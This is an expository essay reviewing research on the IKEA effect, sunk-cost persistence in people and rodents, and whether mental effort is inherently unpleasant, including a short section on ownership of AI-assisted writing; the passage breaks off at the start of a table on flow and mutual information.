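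She also found signs that researchers had left weak results unpublished. Small studies are less precise, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the average, but the small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing. A standard correction, which fills in the results that would make the scatter symmetrical, reduced the average to 0.38. With an average of 0.38, a random builder would outbid a random non-builder about 61 per cent of the time. The correction is rough, because small studies can differ from large ones for other reasons, but the true average is probably below 0.57.

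### The labour itself

Norton and colleagues started from effort justification, which in its simplest form implies that more work produces more value. The Lego experiment counts against that simple form, since people who built a model and then took it apart did more work and handled the pieces for longer, yet bid less. The researchers had predicted this because earlier research suggested that people get satisfaction from completing a task successfully.

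A better test would vary the amount of work and keep everything else the same. Pelled could only make an indirect comparison. In seven of the studies, people "made" an object with a 3D printer, which meant little more than pressing a button. If labour matters, these objects should have gained less value than the others. The average effect was smaller, 0.34 compared with 0.61, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

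This is very weak evidence either way. With only seven studies, the plausible range for the 3D-printing effect ran from just below zero to 0.71, which includes both no effect and a larger-than-average one. The studies had no common measure of effort, and the printed objects were mostly key chains and egg cups, which people may value differently from a T-shirt. Pelled also suggests that using a fairly new technology may have made people feel like active producers even though they did almost nothing.

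### A feeling of competence

Mochon, Norton and Ariely (2012) argue in *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect* that people also value their creations partly because building something successfully proves their ability to themselves and to others.

In Mochon and colleagues' first experiment, 75 people either built a Lego car or examined a finished one. Builders bid $1.20 for the car and the others bid $0.57. Builders also scored higher on competence, which the researchers measured by asking how proud people were of the car and whether they planned to show it off. When the researchers controlled for these scores, the estimated effect of building on bids fell from 62 cents to 29 cents and was no longer statistically significant. People's mood didn't explain the effect in the same way.

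This would be expected if building makes people feel competent and the feeling raises their bids. But people who think more of a car for some other reason are also likely to be prouder of it, which would produce the same result. Mochon and colleagues therefore tried to change how much people needed to feel competent. They asked students to write about a personal value before building or inspecting a storage box. Some wrote about the value that mattered most to them, a common way of boosting people's sense of their own worth, and the rest wrote about one they had ranked ninth.

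Among students who wrote about the less important value, builders bid more than non-builders, 72 cents against 46. Among those who had already received the boost, builders bid 49 cents and non-builders 58, a difference that was not significant. The competence account predicts this pattern, because people who already feel good about themselves have less need for the box as proof of their competence. However, the test of whether the boost changed the effect of building only just reached the usual threshold for significance, with 119 students in four groups.

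Doubting one's ability may also make building more attractive in advance. After attempting four very hard maths problems, 58 per cent of people said they would rather assemble a bookcase themselves than have it delivered ready-made, compared with 33 per cent after four easy ones. In a similar study with 41 people, 74 per cent chose a table that needed assembly after a hard problem, compared with 27 per cent after an easy one. These purchases were imaginary, however, and when Mochon and colleagues asked another 51 people, 92 per cent said they would generally pay more for products that came already assembled. So most people seem to expect assembly to be a drawback, and they value the product more only once they have built it.

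Some of this extra value may be practical. In three experiments, *I made it work* (2021) found that people performed better on tasks with a product they had assembled than with an identical ready-to-use one, apparently because assembling it made them more confident in their ability. If that is right, a self-assembled tool can be more useful to its builder than to anyone else, so the builder's high bid for it isn't necessarily a mistake.

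### A feeling of ownership

People tend to ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Nobody in Norton and colleagues' experiments owned the thing they were bidding on, so legal ownership can't explain the bids. But people can feel that an object is theirs even when they don't legally own it, which psychologists call psychological ownership. They trace this feeling to controlling an object, getting to know it closely and putting something of oneself into it, all of which people do when they build something.

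Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth tested this explanation in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017). They randomly assigned 103 German students to five groups and asked them to bid on rubber-band bracelets, which take a beginner about 20 minutes to make. Students in three of the groups also heard that a start-up might produce the best designs. Barth (2019) reprints the paper with its full results in *Selected Contributions to Psychological Ownership Research in Consumer Behavior*.

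| What people did | Average bid (euros) | Felt ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a ready-made bracelet and wrote about it | 0.29 | 1.6 |
| Made a bracelet | 1.65 | 3.8 |
| Made one that the company might produce | 2.06 | 4.0 |
| As above, but had to stop halfway | 1.53 | 2.9 |
| As above, but had to take it apart afterwards | 0.66 | 2.7 |

Making a bracelet raised people's bids and their feelings of ownership. In a statistical analysis of the first two groups, ownership accounted for about 0.76 euros of the 1.36-euro difference in bids. Pride accounted for almost none of the difference, in contrast to Mochon and colleagues' result. The results may differ because the two teams measured pride differently. Mochon and colleagues asked about pride in the product, while participants in the bracelet study reported whether they felt accomplished, productive and so on, which could reflect pride in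 having done the task.

The bracelet study also included a comparison missing from the study of unfinished boxes. People who had to stop halfway bid five times as much as people who hadn't made anything, and not significantly less than people who had finished. So finishing may matter less than Norton and colleagues thought. The comparison is imperfect because, of these groups, only the people who stopped halfway had heard about the company's plans, but those plans made no significant difference among people who finished.

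The study is less convincing as evidence for ownership, though. The experimenters measured how much people felt the bracelet was theirs but didn't change that feeling separately from the building. Barth's figures also imply that the correlation between felt ownership and bids was about 0.59 among people who simply made a bracelet, but about −0.33 among those who thought the company might produce it, so in that group people who felt more ownership tended to bid less. With 19 people in each group, both numbers are very uncertain, but they don't suggest a dependable connection.

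Pelled's dissertation provides some broader support. In the 13 studies that measured psychological ownership, the effect on value tended to be larger where making the product had raised feelings of ownership more. Pelled suggests that effort may be "peripheral", just one way of triggering a sense of ownership, which would make the IKEA effect a form of the endowment effect. This would explain why the kind of product and the kind of work seem to matter so little. But the 13 studies differ in many other ways, so the pattern can't show that ownership causes the extra value. Only four studies measured competence or similar feelings, too few to compare the two explanations fairly.

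### Children who built monsters

*When and how does labour lead to love?* (Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood, 2018) reports a series of studies of young children that pose a problem for all three explanations. The children rated a foam monster by choosing one of five faces, from very unhappy to very happy. They then stuck foam pieces together to make an identical monster, and rated both. In a separate task, they used a ready-made monster as the counter in a board game. This tested whether handling a monster was enough to make them like it more.

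Among 32 five- and six-year-olds, ratings of the monster they had built rose by 0.82 points, compared with 0.36 for an identical one they hadn't built. Playing with a ready-made monster produced no such gap. Three- and four-year-olds didn't reliably prefer their own creation. Marsh and colleagues repeated the result with 32 more five- and six-year-olds, and found that closely observing a monster to draw it didn't have the same effect as building it.

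The children had spent only about a minute and a half building. In a further study, Marsh and colleagues varied how much effort five- and six-year-olds put in, and it made no difference to how much they overvalued the result. Another study found that ownership alone couldn't explain the children's preference. Marsh and colleagues suggest instead that at about the age of five, children begin to connect the things they make with their idea of themselves, which is closer to the competence account than to the others. But the children didn't value a creation more when it was prominently displayed, so a wish to impress other people doesn't seem to explain their preference.

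Pelled left children out of her analysis and argues that a sense of accomplishment may matter more in childhood than later. The disagreement with the bracelet study is also smaller than it looks, because Sarstedt and colleagues found that ownership explained only part of the higher bids, which is compatible with the claim that ownership alone isn't enough.

Marsh, Gil and Kanngiesser (2022) tested the ownership account in another way in *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect*. If two children build a monster together, each might feel it is only partly theirs and so value it less. The researchers expected this in Britain, where they thought children learn to value independence, but not in India. They had 128 five- and six-year-olds divide ten coins between a monster and another toy to show how much each was worth. After building, children gave their own monster about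 one coin more than they had given the original at the start, and gave the original slightly less than before. Building together didn't significantly reduce this preference in either country. This counts against the ownership account, unless each child felt that the whole monster was theirs.

### Judging other people's work

Effort can also affect how people value things they had no part in making. People who use the effort heuristic treat the effort that seems to have gone into a thing as a sign of how good it is. *IKEA effect*, an online reference entry, traces the idea to a 2004 paper by Kruger and colleagues. Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Owning what one did not make* that the heuristic applies particularly when quality is hard to judge. A gallery visitor who can't tell whether an abstract painting is any good may think more of it after learning that it took a year to paint.

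The visitor is using the painter's effort as a clue to the painting's quality. They have no work of their own to justify, haven't shown any skill and don't feel that the painting is theirs. The painter's effort may be a misleading clue, but the visitor's resulting belief is about the painting, so a knowledgeable critic could change their mind. A builder, by contrast, can stay attached to an object even after learning that another is just as good. The five-year-olds preferred their own monster to the one they had copied, so swapping the two because they were identical would have disappointed them.

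Builders may use the heuristic too. People who fold a crane find out how fiddly it is, and may conclude that a crane is worth more than they had thought. That would help explain why the origami folders expected strangers to bid so much. It might also explain why the Lego builders bid 42 cents for their partner's model, while people who had built nothing bid only 26. But in the second monster study, building one monster raised children's ratings of the identical one less than drawing a monster did. Learning how much work a thing takes therefore doesn't always make people value other examples of it more.

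### Work done partly by an AI tool

Hong and colleagues ask whether people who edit a draft written by an AI system still feel that the result is theirs, even though they did only some of the work. They cite research in which people felt little ownership of AI-generated text but still declared themselves its author, so whether someone claims authorship isn't a reliable guide to how attached they are to the work.

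Hong and colleagues think people can hand over the first draft to a system without feeling less ownership of the work. Directing the system, choosing between its suggestions and revising them can also give a person control over the work and close knowledge of it. On this view, the feeling of ownership depends on whether the person's decisions shaped the result, not on how many hours they spent. The paper is a conceptual analysis with no data of its own, so these claims are still hypotheses.

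The explanations of the IKEA effect lead to different predictions about text written with an AI system. If labour itself adds value, people should value a text less the more of it the AI system wrote. If ownership matters most, a heavily edited AI draft could be worth as much to its editor as a text written from scratch. If competence matters most, the text's value should depend on whether people credit the result to their own skill. An experiment could randomly assign people to write a text themselves, edit an AI draft or accept one unchanged, and then ask them to bid to keep the result.

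Independent judges would also have to rate the texts, because the AI system may change their quality. Hong and colleagues cite a study in which AI assistance raised evaluators' ratings of the creativity of short stories, especially those by less creative writers. A writer might therefore bid as much for an AI-assisted story as for one written alone, because the story's higher quality offsets the writer's weaker sense of ownership.

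## Persisting because of what has already been spent

In most experiments on the IKEA effect, people were asked what the result was worth to them after they had finished building it. But people also have to decide whether to continue with things they haven't finished. Suppose the builder is halfway through the bookshelf by Saturday evening and notices that a nearby shop sells one they would like better. The day's work is a sunk cost, since the builder can't get it back. Many people would feel that stopping now would waste it.

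According to standard economic theory, the builder should ignore the Saturday, because it is gone whatever they decide. Write S for the sunk cost, C for the cost of the work still to do, and, as before, V for the value of the goal and p for the chance of reaching it. Carrying on leaves the builder with

p × V − C − S

and stopping leaves them with −S. Since S appears in both, it cancels out. The builder should carry on only if p × V is at least C, and only if they have nothing better to do instead.

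People show a sunk-cost effect when they are more likely to continue because they have already spent more, even though their prospects are the same. Olivola (2018) calls this a fallacy because people end up with an option they would have rejected without the earlier investment.

### Theatre tickets and unfinished projects

Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer reported the best-known experiment on the effect in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). Sixty people bought season tickets at a university theatre and, at random, paid the normal price of 15 dollars or received a discount of 2 or 7 dollars. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those with the small discount and 3.29 for those with the large one. In the second half of the season, the groups no longer differed reliably.

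Chance decided who got a discount, so the people who paid in full were probably no keener on theatre than the others. Once they had their tickets, going to a play cost everyone the same. But a discount of 7 dollars had practically the same effect as one of 2 dollars, which is odd, because if people go to plays because of the money they have spent, those who spent least should go least. Perhaps any discount made the plays seem less worth seeing, in which case sunk money wasn't the only cause.

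The theatregoers were deciding whether to use something they had already paid for, which researchers call a utilization decision. The builder with half a bookshelf faces a progress decision, because the shelf will be of no use without more work. Sunk money seems to matter in both cases. A meta-analysis of about 100 results from research up to 2013 found an average effect of 0.58 of a standard deviation for utilization decisions and 0.44 for progress decisions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

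The effect on utilization decisions was weaker when more time had passed since the payment, which fits the second half of the theatre season. The effect on progress decisions was stronger after a long delay, though people have often put more time and effort, as well as more money, into older projects. Training in economics didn't reliably protect people from the effect in either kind of decision.

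Most of these studies asked people what they would do in an imaginary situation, but Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010), in *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, sold a water purifier to households in Zambia at different prices. They found no consistent evidence that people who paid more used it more. However, a household can save the purifier for later, so not using it right away doesn't waste it the way missing a play wastes a ticket.

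### Whether time works like money

Effort already spent might not affect persistence the way money does, since people keep track of their money but rarely of how hard they have worked. Researchers have tested time more often than effort. The two overlap but aren't the same, because an hour in a waiting room takes almost no effort.

In 2001, Dilip Soman argued that the sunk-cost effect is weaker for time than for money because people can't store or replace time, find it harder to add up, and don't routinely account for it. After reviewers had approved their plan, Petrov, Chan and colleagues repeated three of his experiments with 821 Americans in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (2023).

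Soman asked people to imagine choosing between a play and a rock concert. In the scenario, they had spent more on the theatre ticket but would rather go to the concert. If they had spent money on the tickets, 62 per cent chose the play, but only 5 per cent did if they had spent time. In the replication, the figures were 48 and 13 per cent.

In another study, people imagined entering a competition for inventors with either a rocket engine or a solar-powered pump. Both would take the same resources to finish, but last year's winner had also worked on a rocket engine, which made the engine less promising. Some people read that they had already put a lot of money or time into the engine, and others read nothing about past investment.

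| Resource | Already spent on the engine | Chose the engine: Soman | Chose the engine: Petrov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes | 55.1% | 31.0% |
| Money | No | 24.0% | 10.9% |
| Time | Yes | 20.4% | 34.5% |
| Time | No | 19.0% | 7.1% |

Soman's participants ignored the time they had spent, but those in the replication took it into account. Time had a slightly larger effect than money in the replication, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Soman also found that people became more sensitive to sunk time after a class on thinking about time as economists do. Petrov and colleagues found no such change, but they used a short text instead of a class.

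Soman was one of the reviewers of the replication, and his comments appear with the editor's assessment, Chambers's *Mixed evidence for the hypothesis that sunk cost effects are weaker for time* (2023). He was most intrigued that time mattered so much more in one experiment than in the other. One possible reason is that the tickets involve a utilization decision and the inventions a progress decision, and sunk time may matter mainly when people have something to finish. But the two scenarios also differ in many other ways, and nobody in these experiments had actually spent any time or money.

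### Sunk mental effort

Cunha and Caldieraro reported in 2009 that mental effort can also act as a sunk cost. Their participants imagined choosing a product and then hearing about a slightly better one. They were more likely to stay with their original choice if it had taken more thought. Ross Otto repeated the study several times and did not find the effect. *Throwing good effort after bad* (2026), which he wrote with Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues, argues that the earlier studies all used decisions poorly suited to detecting it. These were utilization decisions, in which people get something whichever option they pick. In a progress decision, stopping means that all the earlier effort was for nothing, so its influence should be easier to detect.

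Bogdanov and colleagues tested 36 people in a laboratory and then 89 online. Each person considered 216 imaginary projects in the laboratory or 162 online. They believed that the experimenters would pick five projects at random and pay a dollar for each one that had succeeded. For each project, a screen showed how hard the next arithmetic problem would be and the project's chance of success, which was 40, 50 or 60 per cent. People had five seconds to accept or refuse. Those who accepted saw a problem for three seconds, such as 9 + 2 − 8 − 1 or the harder 5 + 7 − 4 + 3, and then picked the answer from three options. They knew that the project's success depended only on the stated chance, not on their answer.

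A third of the projects needed only one problem. In the rest, people learned after solving the first problem that the project would fail unless they solved another. They saw a new difficulty and a new chance of success, and could continue or give up. Bogdanov and colleagues compared these decisions with the decisions to accept one-problem projects. People saw the same terms in both cases, but when they decided whether to continue, they had already solved a problem for the project.

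The table shows how often a typical participant would agree to the next problem if the chance of success were 50 per cent. The percentages follow from the regression coefficients that Bogdanov and colleagues published.

| Next problem | Nothing done yet | After an easy problem | After a hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (laboratory) | 84% | 96% | 94% |
| Hard (laboratory) | 63% | 89% | 93% |
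| Easy (online) | 75% | 96% | 93% |
| Hard (online) | 48% | 86% | 93% |

People were much more willing to continue a project than to start one, a pattern found in 84 per cent of individuals in the laboratory and 92 per cent online. But sunk costs may not explain all of the difference. People considering a new project knew that they might have to solve two problems, whereas those deciding whether to continue had only one left. Someone who accepted a new project and never gave up would have to solve one and two-thirds problems on average. So even a person who ignored sunk costs had a reason to be more willing to work on a project already under way. Bogdanov and colleagues also acknowledge that people had spent more time, as well as more effort, on those projects.

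Comparing easy first problems with hard ones largely avoids both difficulties, because one problem remains in either case and people took only slightly longer over the hard ones, by an average of 70 milliseconds in the laboratory and 2 milliseconds online. This comparison gives weaker support for a sunk-cost effect. A hard first problem made people more willing to take on a second hard one, but it made no difference on average across easy and hard second problems. When the second problem was easy, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction.

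Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that people accept easy problems so readily that past effort can do little to change their choice. They also consider whether solving a hard problem gave people the confidence to try another, but think this is unlikely to be the full explanation because people got no feedback on their answers. Confidence would still explain why a hard first problem made people more likely to accept the next one only when that one was hard too.

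### Waiting for food and videos

Animals are a useful test because they are unlikely to worry about looking wasteful. In 2012, Wikenheiser and Redish called the evidence that sunk costs affect other species "at best mixed" in *Sunk costs account for rats' decisions on an intertemporal foraging task*. Some researchers had suggested that the effect requires complicated reasoning that animals lack. In 2018, Brian Sweis and colleagues reported in *Science* that mice, rats and people all showed it. A New York Times article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Mice treat sunk costs as real* (2018), reported that the rodents were just as likely as people to be influenced by sunk costs.

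The mice and rats ran around a track with four feeding sites, each offering a different flavour of pellet. When an animal arrived at a site, the pitch of a tone signalled how long it would have to wait for the food, from one to 30 seconds. The countdown began only when the animal moved from an "offer zone" into a "wait zone". It could still leave during the countdown, but it then lost the pellet. *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* (Kazinka, MacDonald and Redish, 2021) describes a similar computer task for people. They had 30 minutes to collect four-second videos of kittens, landscapes, dancing and bike accidents, and a download bar showed how long each would take.

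Suppose a mouse has 10 seconds left to wait, either after 5 seconds of a 15-second wait or after 15 seconds of a 25-second wait. If it considers only the future, it should be equally likely to stay in both cases. But all three species were more likely to stay when they had already waited longer. Time spent in the offer zone had no such effect, although that also used up the session.

Waiting takes little effort, but *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice* applies the same kind of analysis to lever presses. The mice often returned to a lever that needed an unreasonable number of presses and kept pressing until they got the food. The paper treats sensitivity to sunk costs as one reason they did worse than they could have.

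A later study of the waiting tasks found that the effect depends on the time remaining as well as the time spent. Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022), in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions*, estimated the longest wait that each subject would usually accept for each reward. For example, a mouse might usually accept up to 18 seconds for one flavour but have just accepted 25. While more than 18 seconds remained, having waited longer made the mouse more likely to stay. Once less than 18 seconds remained, the time it had spent hardly mattered. Five of the six data sets showed this difference, and the exception was the one from people tested in a laboratory.

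Redish and colleagues think that subjects who leave are correcting the mistake of accepting such a long wait. The longer they have waited, the bigger the mistake, which may make them reluctant to leave. Attention also seems to matter. Kazinka and colleagues found the effect online among people who otherwise made sensible economic choices, but the effect disappeared when people also had to click a button whenever it changed colour.

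### Impatient subjects leave early

Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022), in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, argue that these results could arise even if no animal or person took past waiting into account. To measure the effect of having waited five seconds, researchers take every trial on which the subject waited at least that long, as *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* describes, and count how many ended with the reward. Ott and colleagues object that this leaves out the trials on which the subject had already quit.

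Suppose a mouse waits as long as necessary on half of its visits to a feeding site and gives up after five seconds on the other half. Waiting doesn't change how much it wants the food on any given visit. The mouse makes 100 visits that require an eight-second wait and 100 that require an 18-second wait.

| | 8-second wait | 18-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| Visits on which the mouse starts waiting | 100 | 100 |
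| Visits on which it is still there with 8 seconds left | 100 | 50 |
| Visits on which it gets the food | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of finishing with 8 seconds left | 50% | 100% |

With eight seconds left to wait, the mouse stays to the end half the time if it hasn't waited yet, and every time if it has already waited ten seconds. Its persistence appears to double because the visits on which it was impatient had all ended by then. The mouse valued the food no more than before.

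Selection can also happen before the waiting starts, because a subject has to be more motivated to accept a 25-second wait than a 15-second one. When ten seconds remain, the subjects who accepted the longer wait will therefore tend to be more motivated.

Ott and colleagues simulated an agent whose willingness to wait differs from trial to trial and also drifts at random during the wait. The agent quits if its willingness falls below a threshold, which starts at the length of the wait and drops by one every second. Redish and colleagues ran the same simulation and agree that it produces the apparent sunk-cost effect. The simulation also produces a stronger effect when the remaining wait is a bad deal, so this finding is not evidence for either explanation over the other.

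However, they dispute that selection is the cause. When they made the simulated agent accept every offer, the apparent effect was at least as strong as before. Across many settings, its size also didn't depend on how much keener than average the remaining agents had been at the start. They attribute the effect to two parts of the model that reflect time spent: the threshold for quitting falls during the wait, and the agent's willingness has more time to drift upwards.

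This reply doesn't rule out selection. The threshold always equals the number of seconds left, so two agents with ten seconds to go face the same threshold however long they have waited. Willingness drifts down as often as up, but agents whose willingness falls too low quit, so those who remain tend to be the ones whose willingness has risen. This is still selection, but it depends on the agents' current willingness rather than their initial willingness.

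Redish and colleagues have a stronger argument from the behaviour of individual animals. When they fitted the model to each animal's choices about which offers to accept, it couldn't reproduce both the animal's apparent sensitivity to sunk costs and how its chance of finishing depended on the length of the wait. This counts against that model, though another model based on selection might fit better. The effect of distraction is also hard for Ott and colleagues to explain, unless distracted people quit less often, which would weaken any selection effect.

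A better experiment would stop subjects from leaving during the first part of a long wait. If the mouse in the example couldn't leave until eight seconds remained, its impatient visits would still be counted. It would then finish half its visits after either wait, unless the waiting itself had made it more persistent.

Selection of this kind can't explain the results with theatre tickets or inventions, where chance determined how much people had spent. It may help explain the results with arithmetic problems, because people faced a second problem only on projects they had agreed to start. The analysis allowed for some people being keener than others overall, but not for changes in the same person's keenness over time. Someone who got tired and refused everything for ten minutes would lower the figures for new projects but not for continued ones. Accepting a hard first problem also takes more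 willingness than accepting an easy one, so people who accepted a hard one may have been more willing at that moment to do another.

### Good reasons to continue

People who continue with something they have worked on may do so because less work remains, rather than because they are honouring a sunk cost. Suppose a finished bookshelf would be worth 50 dollars to its builder, and building it takes toil equivalent to losing 60 dollars. The builder shouldn't start. But if they have started anyway and only 20 dollars' worth of toil remains, they should finish, because the shelf is worth more than the remaining toil. An observer who sees only the total effort might wrongly conclude that the shelf is worth at least 60 dollars to them.

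People also learn as they work. A builder who has cut every board accurately has reason to be more confident that the shelf will stand up, and may find the remaining work easier after the practice. The builder may also learn that the wood is rotten, which is a good reason to stop no matter how much work they have already done.

Past effort can even be evidence that a goal is worth pursuing. Redish and colleagues give the examples of a runner near the end of a marathon and a student finishing a PhD thesis. Exhausted people may overestimate how hard the last part will be and forget why they wanted to finish. Their past effort is a sign that the goal once seemed worth it to them, and can help them keep going. Relying on that sign is sensible only if they had good reasons to begin with.

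Stopping can also have drawbacks. Someone who abandons a joint project may let down their partners and find it harder to attract new ones. And people who know that they hate waste can use this to their advantage, for example by paying for a year's gym membership in advance to make themselves go. The sunk cost then influences their later choices, as they intended.

### Persisting without liking the goal more

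Someone who continues because of a sunk cost may just want to avoid admitting a loss or looking wasteful. Write L for how unpleasant it would be to write off what they have spent. They will continue if

p × V − C ≥ −L, and therefore if V ≥ (C − L) / p

Suppose the builder has 30 dollars' worth of work left on the bookshelf, is certain to succeed, and would feel giving up as a loss of 15 dollars. They will then finish even if the shelf is worth only 15 dollars to them, as it was before they began. Dissonance theory, by contrast, implies that they would persuade themselves the shelf was better than they had thought.

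The choice between the play and the concert illustrates the difference. Participants were told that they preferred the concert, yet in the replication nearly half of those who had paid with money chose the play. Unless they disregarded what they were told, they can't all have chosen it because they liked it more. Olivola notes in his review of the replication that people in his own experiments honoured time that somebody else had spent. It is hard to see how they could have been justifying their own hard work.

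Sometimes persistence and liking may increase together. Petrov and colleagues cite a study of 46 students by Silva Castillo and colleagues (2020), in which those who had invested more time valued the outcome more. Friedman and colleagues report that people also tend to think investing in a goal makes a person want it more. But most studies of sunk costs record only whether people continue. Arkes and Blumer's ticket counts show that people who had paid full price went to more plays at first, but not whether they enjoyed the plays more.

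## Enjoying effort, learning to value it and choosing it in advance

A builder who finishes a bookshelf only because they hate to waste a Saturday may dislike every hour of the work, but other people seek out hard work that nobody has asked of them. Loewenstein (1999), in *Because It Is There*, used mountaineers to challenge economists' theory of utility, which explains choices by the benefits people expect from them. Climbers endure cold, hunger, exhaustion and altitude sickness, and many die. According to a summary by Greenbook, a website for market researchers, neither sensory pleasure nor wealth can explain why anyone accepts such "unrelenting misery".

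Loewenstein looked for climbers' motives in the literature of mountaineering, because climbers who are asked directly tend to give answers like George Mallory's "because it is there". He found several motives besides pleasure. Climbers want to prove something to themselves, reach a goal once they have set it, master a difficult skill and find meaning. Someone could have all of these motives and still hate the climbing. So we can't conclude that effort feels good because people volunteer for it, or that a climb is worthless to them because they are miserable on the way up.

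### Whether effort feels bad

Psychologists have often inferred that effort is unpleasant from seeing people avoid it. In *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024) looked instead at what people say they feel. They combined 170 studies in which 4,670 people did 358 different tasks. Fighter pilots flew simulated missions, surgeons operated on real patients, and people who rarely took trains tried to find their way around a virtual Paris station. After each task, people filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a short questionnaire usually scored from 0 to 100. They rated, among other things, how hard they had to work and how "insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed, and annoyed" they were.

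Tasks that people found more effortful also left them feeling worse. For each extra point of effort, the average rating of negative feelings rose by 0.85 points, with a plausible range from 0.73 to 0.96. The link held for long and short tasks, for repetitive and varied ones, and for people with and without a university education. Of the 15 features that David and colleagues examined, only the continent made a significant difference. The link was weaker in Asia than in Europe or North America, though still clear. David and colleagues conclude that mental effort is inherently unpleasant.

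That leaves them to explain why millions of people play chess. They argue that people enjoy chess despite the effort, because the pleasure of winning or feeling competent outweighs it. A player who says the game was fun is describing the whole experience, which can be positive even if the thinking was unpleasant. The bad feelings were also fairly mild. People rated them at about 35 out of 100 across all the tasks.

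The main weakness of this evidence is that it compares whole tasks using participants' average ratings. A task that people often fail will probably score higher on both effort and frustration than one they rarely fail, even if the people who try hardest at each task are the least frustrated. David and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also acknowledge that none of the studies in their analysis deliberately varied how hard people worked. Most of the studies paid people a fixed amount, or nothing extra, so those with demanding tasks may have felt underpaid. People may also have concluded that a task took a lot of effort because it had put them in a bad mood.

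Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, also argue that the effort question measures how difficult the task was rather than how intensely people were thinking. The wording supports them, because the question asks how hard people *had to* work. Effort doesn't always rise with difficulty. In one study that David and colleagues describe, people's hearts worked harder as a mental task became more difficult, but not when it was impossible. A person facing an impossible task might well report a high workload and a lot of frustration while hardly trying.

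Grund and colleagues also doubt whether the analysis included any activities that people had started on their own initiative. Theories of intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, predict that more effort goes with fewer bad feelings in such activities. David and colleagues had considered a similar objection. They reasoned that intrinsic motivation should be higher in tasks that give people some control, feedback or company, and found no sign that effort felt better in those tasks. But choosing a route in a driving simulator is very different from deciding to spend the evening on a crossword. Some of the comparisons were also imprecise. Only 47 tasks gave continuous feedback on performance, and the results are compatible with feedback having considerably weakened the link between effort and bad feelings or having strengthened it.

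Research on single tasks suggests that effort and unpleasantness are related but separable. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people rated their effort and discomfort during a demanding memory task. Changes in the two ratings had a correlation of 0.46, so one accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. As the task went on, effort ratings tended to fall while discomfort rose. Discomfort, but not effort, predicted whether people would be willing to repeat the task.

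*Bumpy ride ahead* varied how much effort people expected by signalling whether they were about to search a display for an easy or a difficult target. Before the search, they saw a picture and reported whether it made them feel pleasant or unpleasant. The researchers analysed the answers with a model in which evidence for each feeling builds up until there is enough to choose one. When people expected a difficult search, evidence for the unpleasant feeling built up faster, but only if the picture was unpleasant. So the prospect of effort can make people feel worse, but the researchers didn't find the same effect they had predicted for pleasant pictures.

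### Avoiding waste

In the opinion paper *Do people really avoid effort?* (2026), André, Roy Baumeister, Guido Gendolla and Michel Audiffren argue that people avoid wasted effort rather than effort itself. They see effort as a neutral cost, like money. Someone who refuses to pay 10 dollars for a coffee that costs 4 dollars next door doesn't necessarily hate spending money. Similarly, people who choose the easier of two tasks with the same reward may do so only because the extra work would get them nothing.

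In Neuroscience News' *Humans Avoid Wasted Effort Rather Than Exertion*, André argues that if effort were unpleasant by nature, children should dislike it from an early age, but infants show no such dislike. Ten-month-olds who have watched an adult persevere with a difficult task try harder to solve a problem themselves. At around six, children smile more after succeeding at something difficult than at something easy. Adults and animals prefer less work only when the rewards are equal, and this preference goes away once the benefits justify the effort. André also points out that busy people are happier than idle ones, even when they were forced to be busy.

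Much of this is compatible with effort being unpleasant. Leonard, Lee and Schulz also found in *Infants make more attempts to achieve a goal* that 15-month-olds tried more often after seeing an adult persist. The infants may have learned from the adult that trying works, which is a good reason to put up with something unpleasant. Even if effort were inherently aversive, contrast would produce the smiles André describes, because success is a bigger relief after a hard task, though she says that none of the findings about children would be possible in that case.

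Effort would lead to the same decisions whether it was a neutral cost or an unpleasant one, because people would still avoid it when it brought nothing extra and accept it when the reward was large enough. The two sides disagree about how effort feels, but André's case rests mostly on what people do. David and colleagues did ask people how they felt, but apparently mostly in tasks that somebody else had chosen. André also accepts that effort can become unpleasant for some people, for example when the brain's dopamine system is less active than usual.

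Both sides could make more progress if they knew why effort is costly. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026) point out that economic accounts assume a cost without explaining where it comes from. One proposal is that effort is costly because concentrating on one task means giving up the chance to do another, so it needn't feel bad when someone has nothing better to do. Another is that mental work has a biological cost in the brain, which would be present even during a favourite hobby. An experiment could let people choose their own activity, vary how intensely they have to concentrate without changing how often they succeed, and ask them every few minutes how they feel.

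Both positions are compatible with the idea that effort can add value. Bijleveld told his employer, Radboud University, that when you work hard on something "it becomes more meaningful". He therefore expects generative AI to spare people some annoying thinking but make the results less rewarding.

### Flow and the match between skill and challenge

In the 1970s, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi gave the name "flow" to a state in which people are so absorbed in an activity that they forget about everything else. He found it among people doing demanding activities, including chess players, rock climbers and surgeons. It tends to occur when people have a clear goal, can tell at once how they are doing, and face a challenge that matches their skill. They become anxious if the challenge is far beyond their skill and bored if it is far below it.

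In *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow* (2022), David Melnikoff, Ryan Carlson and Paul Stillman offer a mathematical explanation. They propose that flow depends on how closely the means a person uses are connected with the result they want. They measure this with mutual information, a quantity that describes how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write m for how an attempt goes, such as a hit or a miss at darts, and e for the result, such as winning or losing a prize. The mutual information is

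I(M; E) = sum, over all combinations of m and e, of p(m, e) × log₂ [p(m, e) / (p(m) × p(e))]

where p stands for the probability of each event. If hits and prizes have nothing to do with each other, p(m, e) equals p(m) × p(e), the logarithm is zero, and so is the total. The table works out four versions of the darts game, with the result in bits, the usual unit of information.

| Version of the game | Chance of a hit | Chance of a prize after a hit | Chance of a prize after a miss | Mutual information |
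|---|---|---|---|---|
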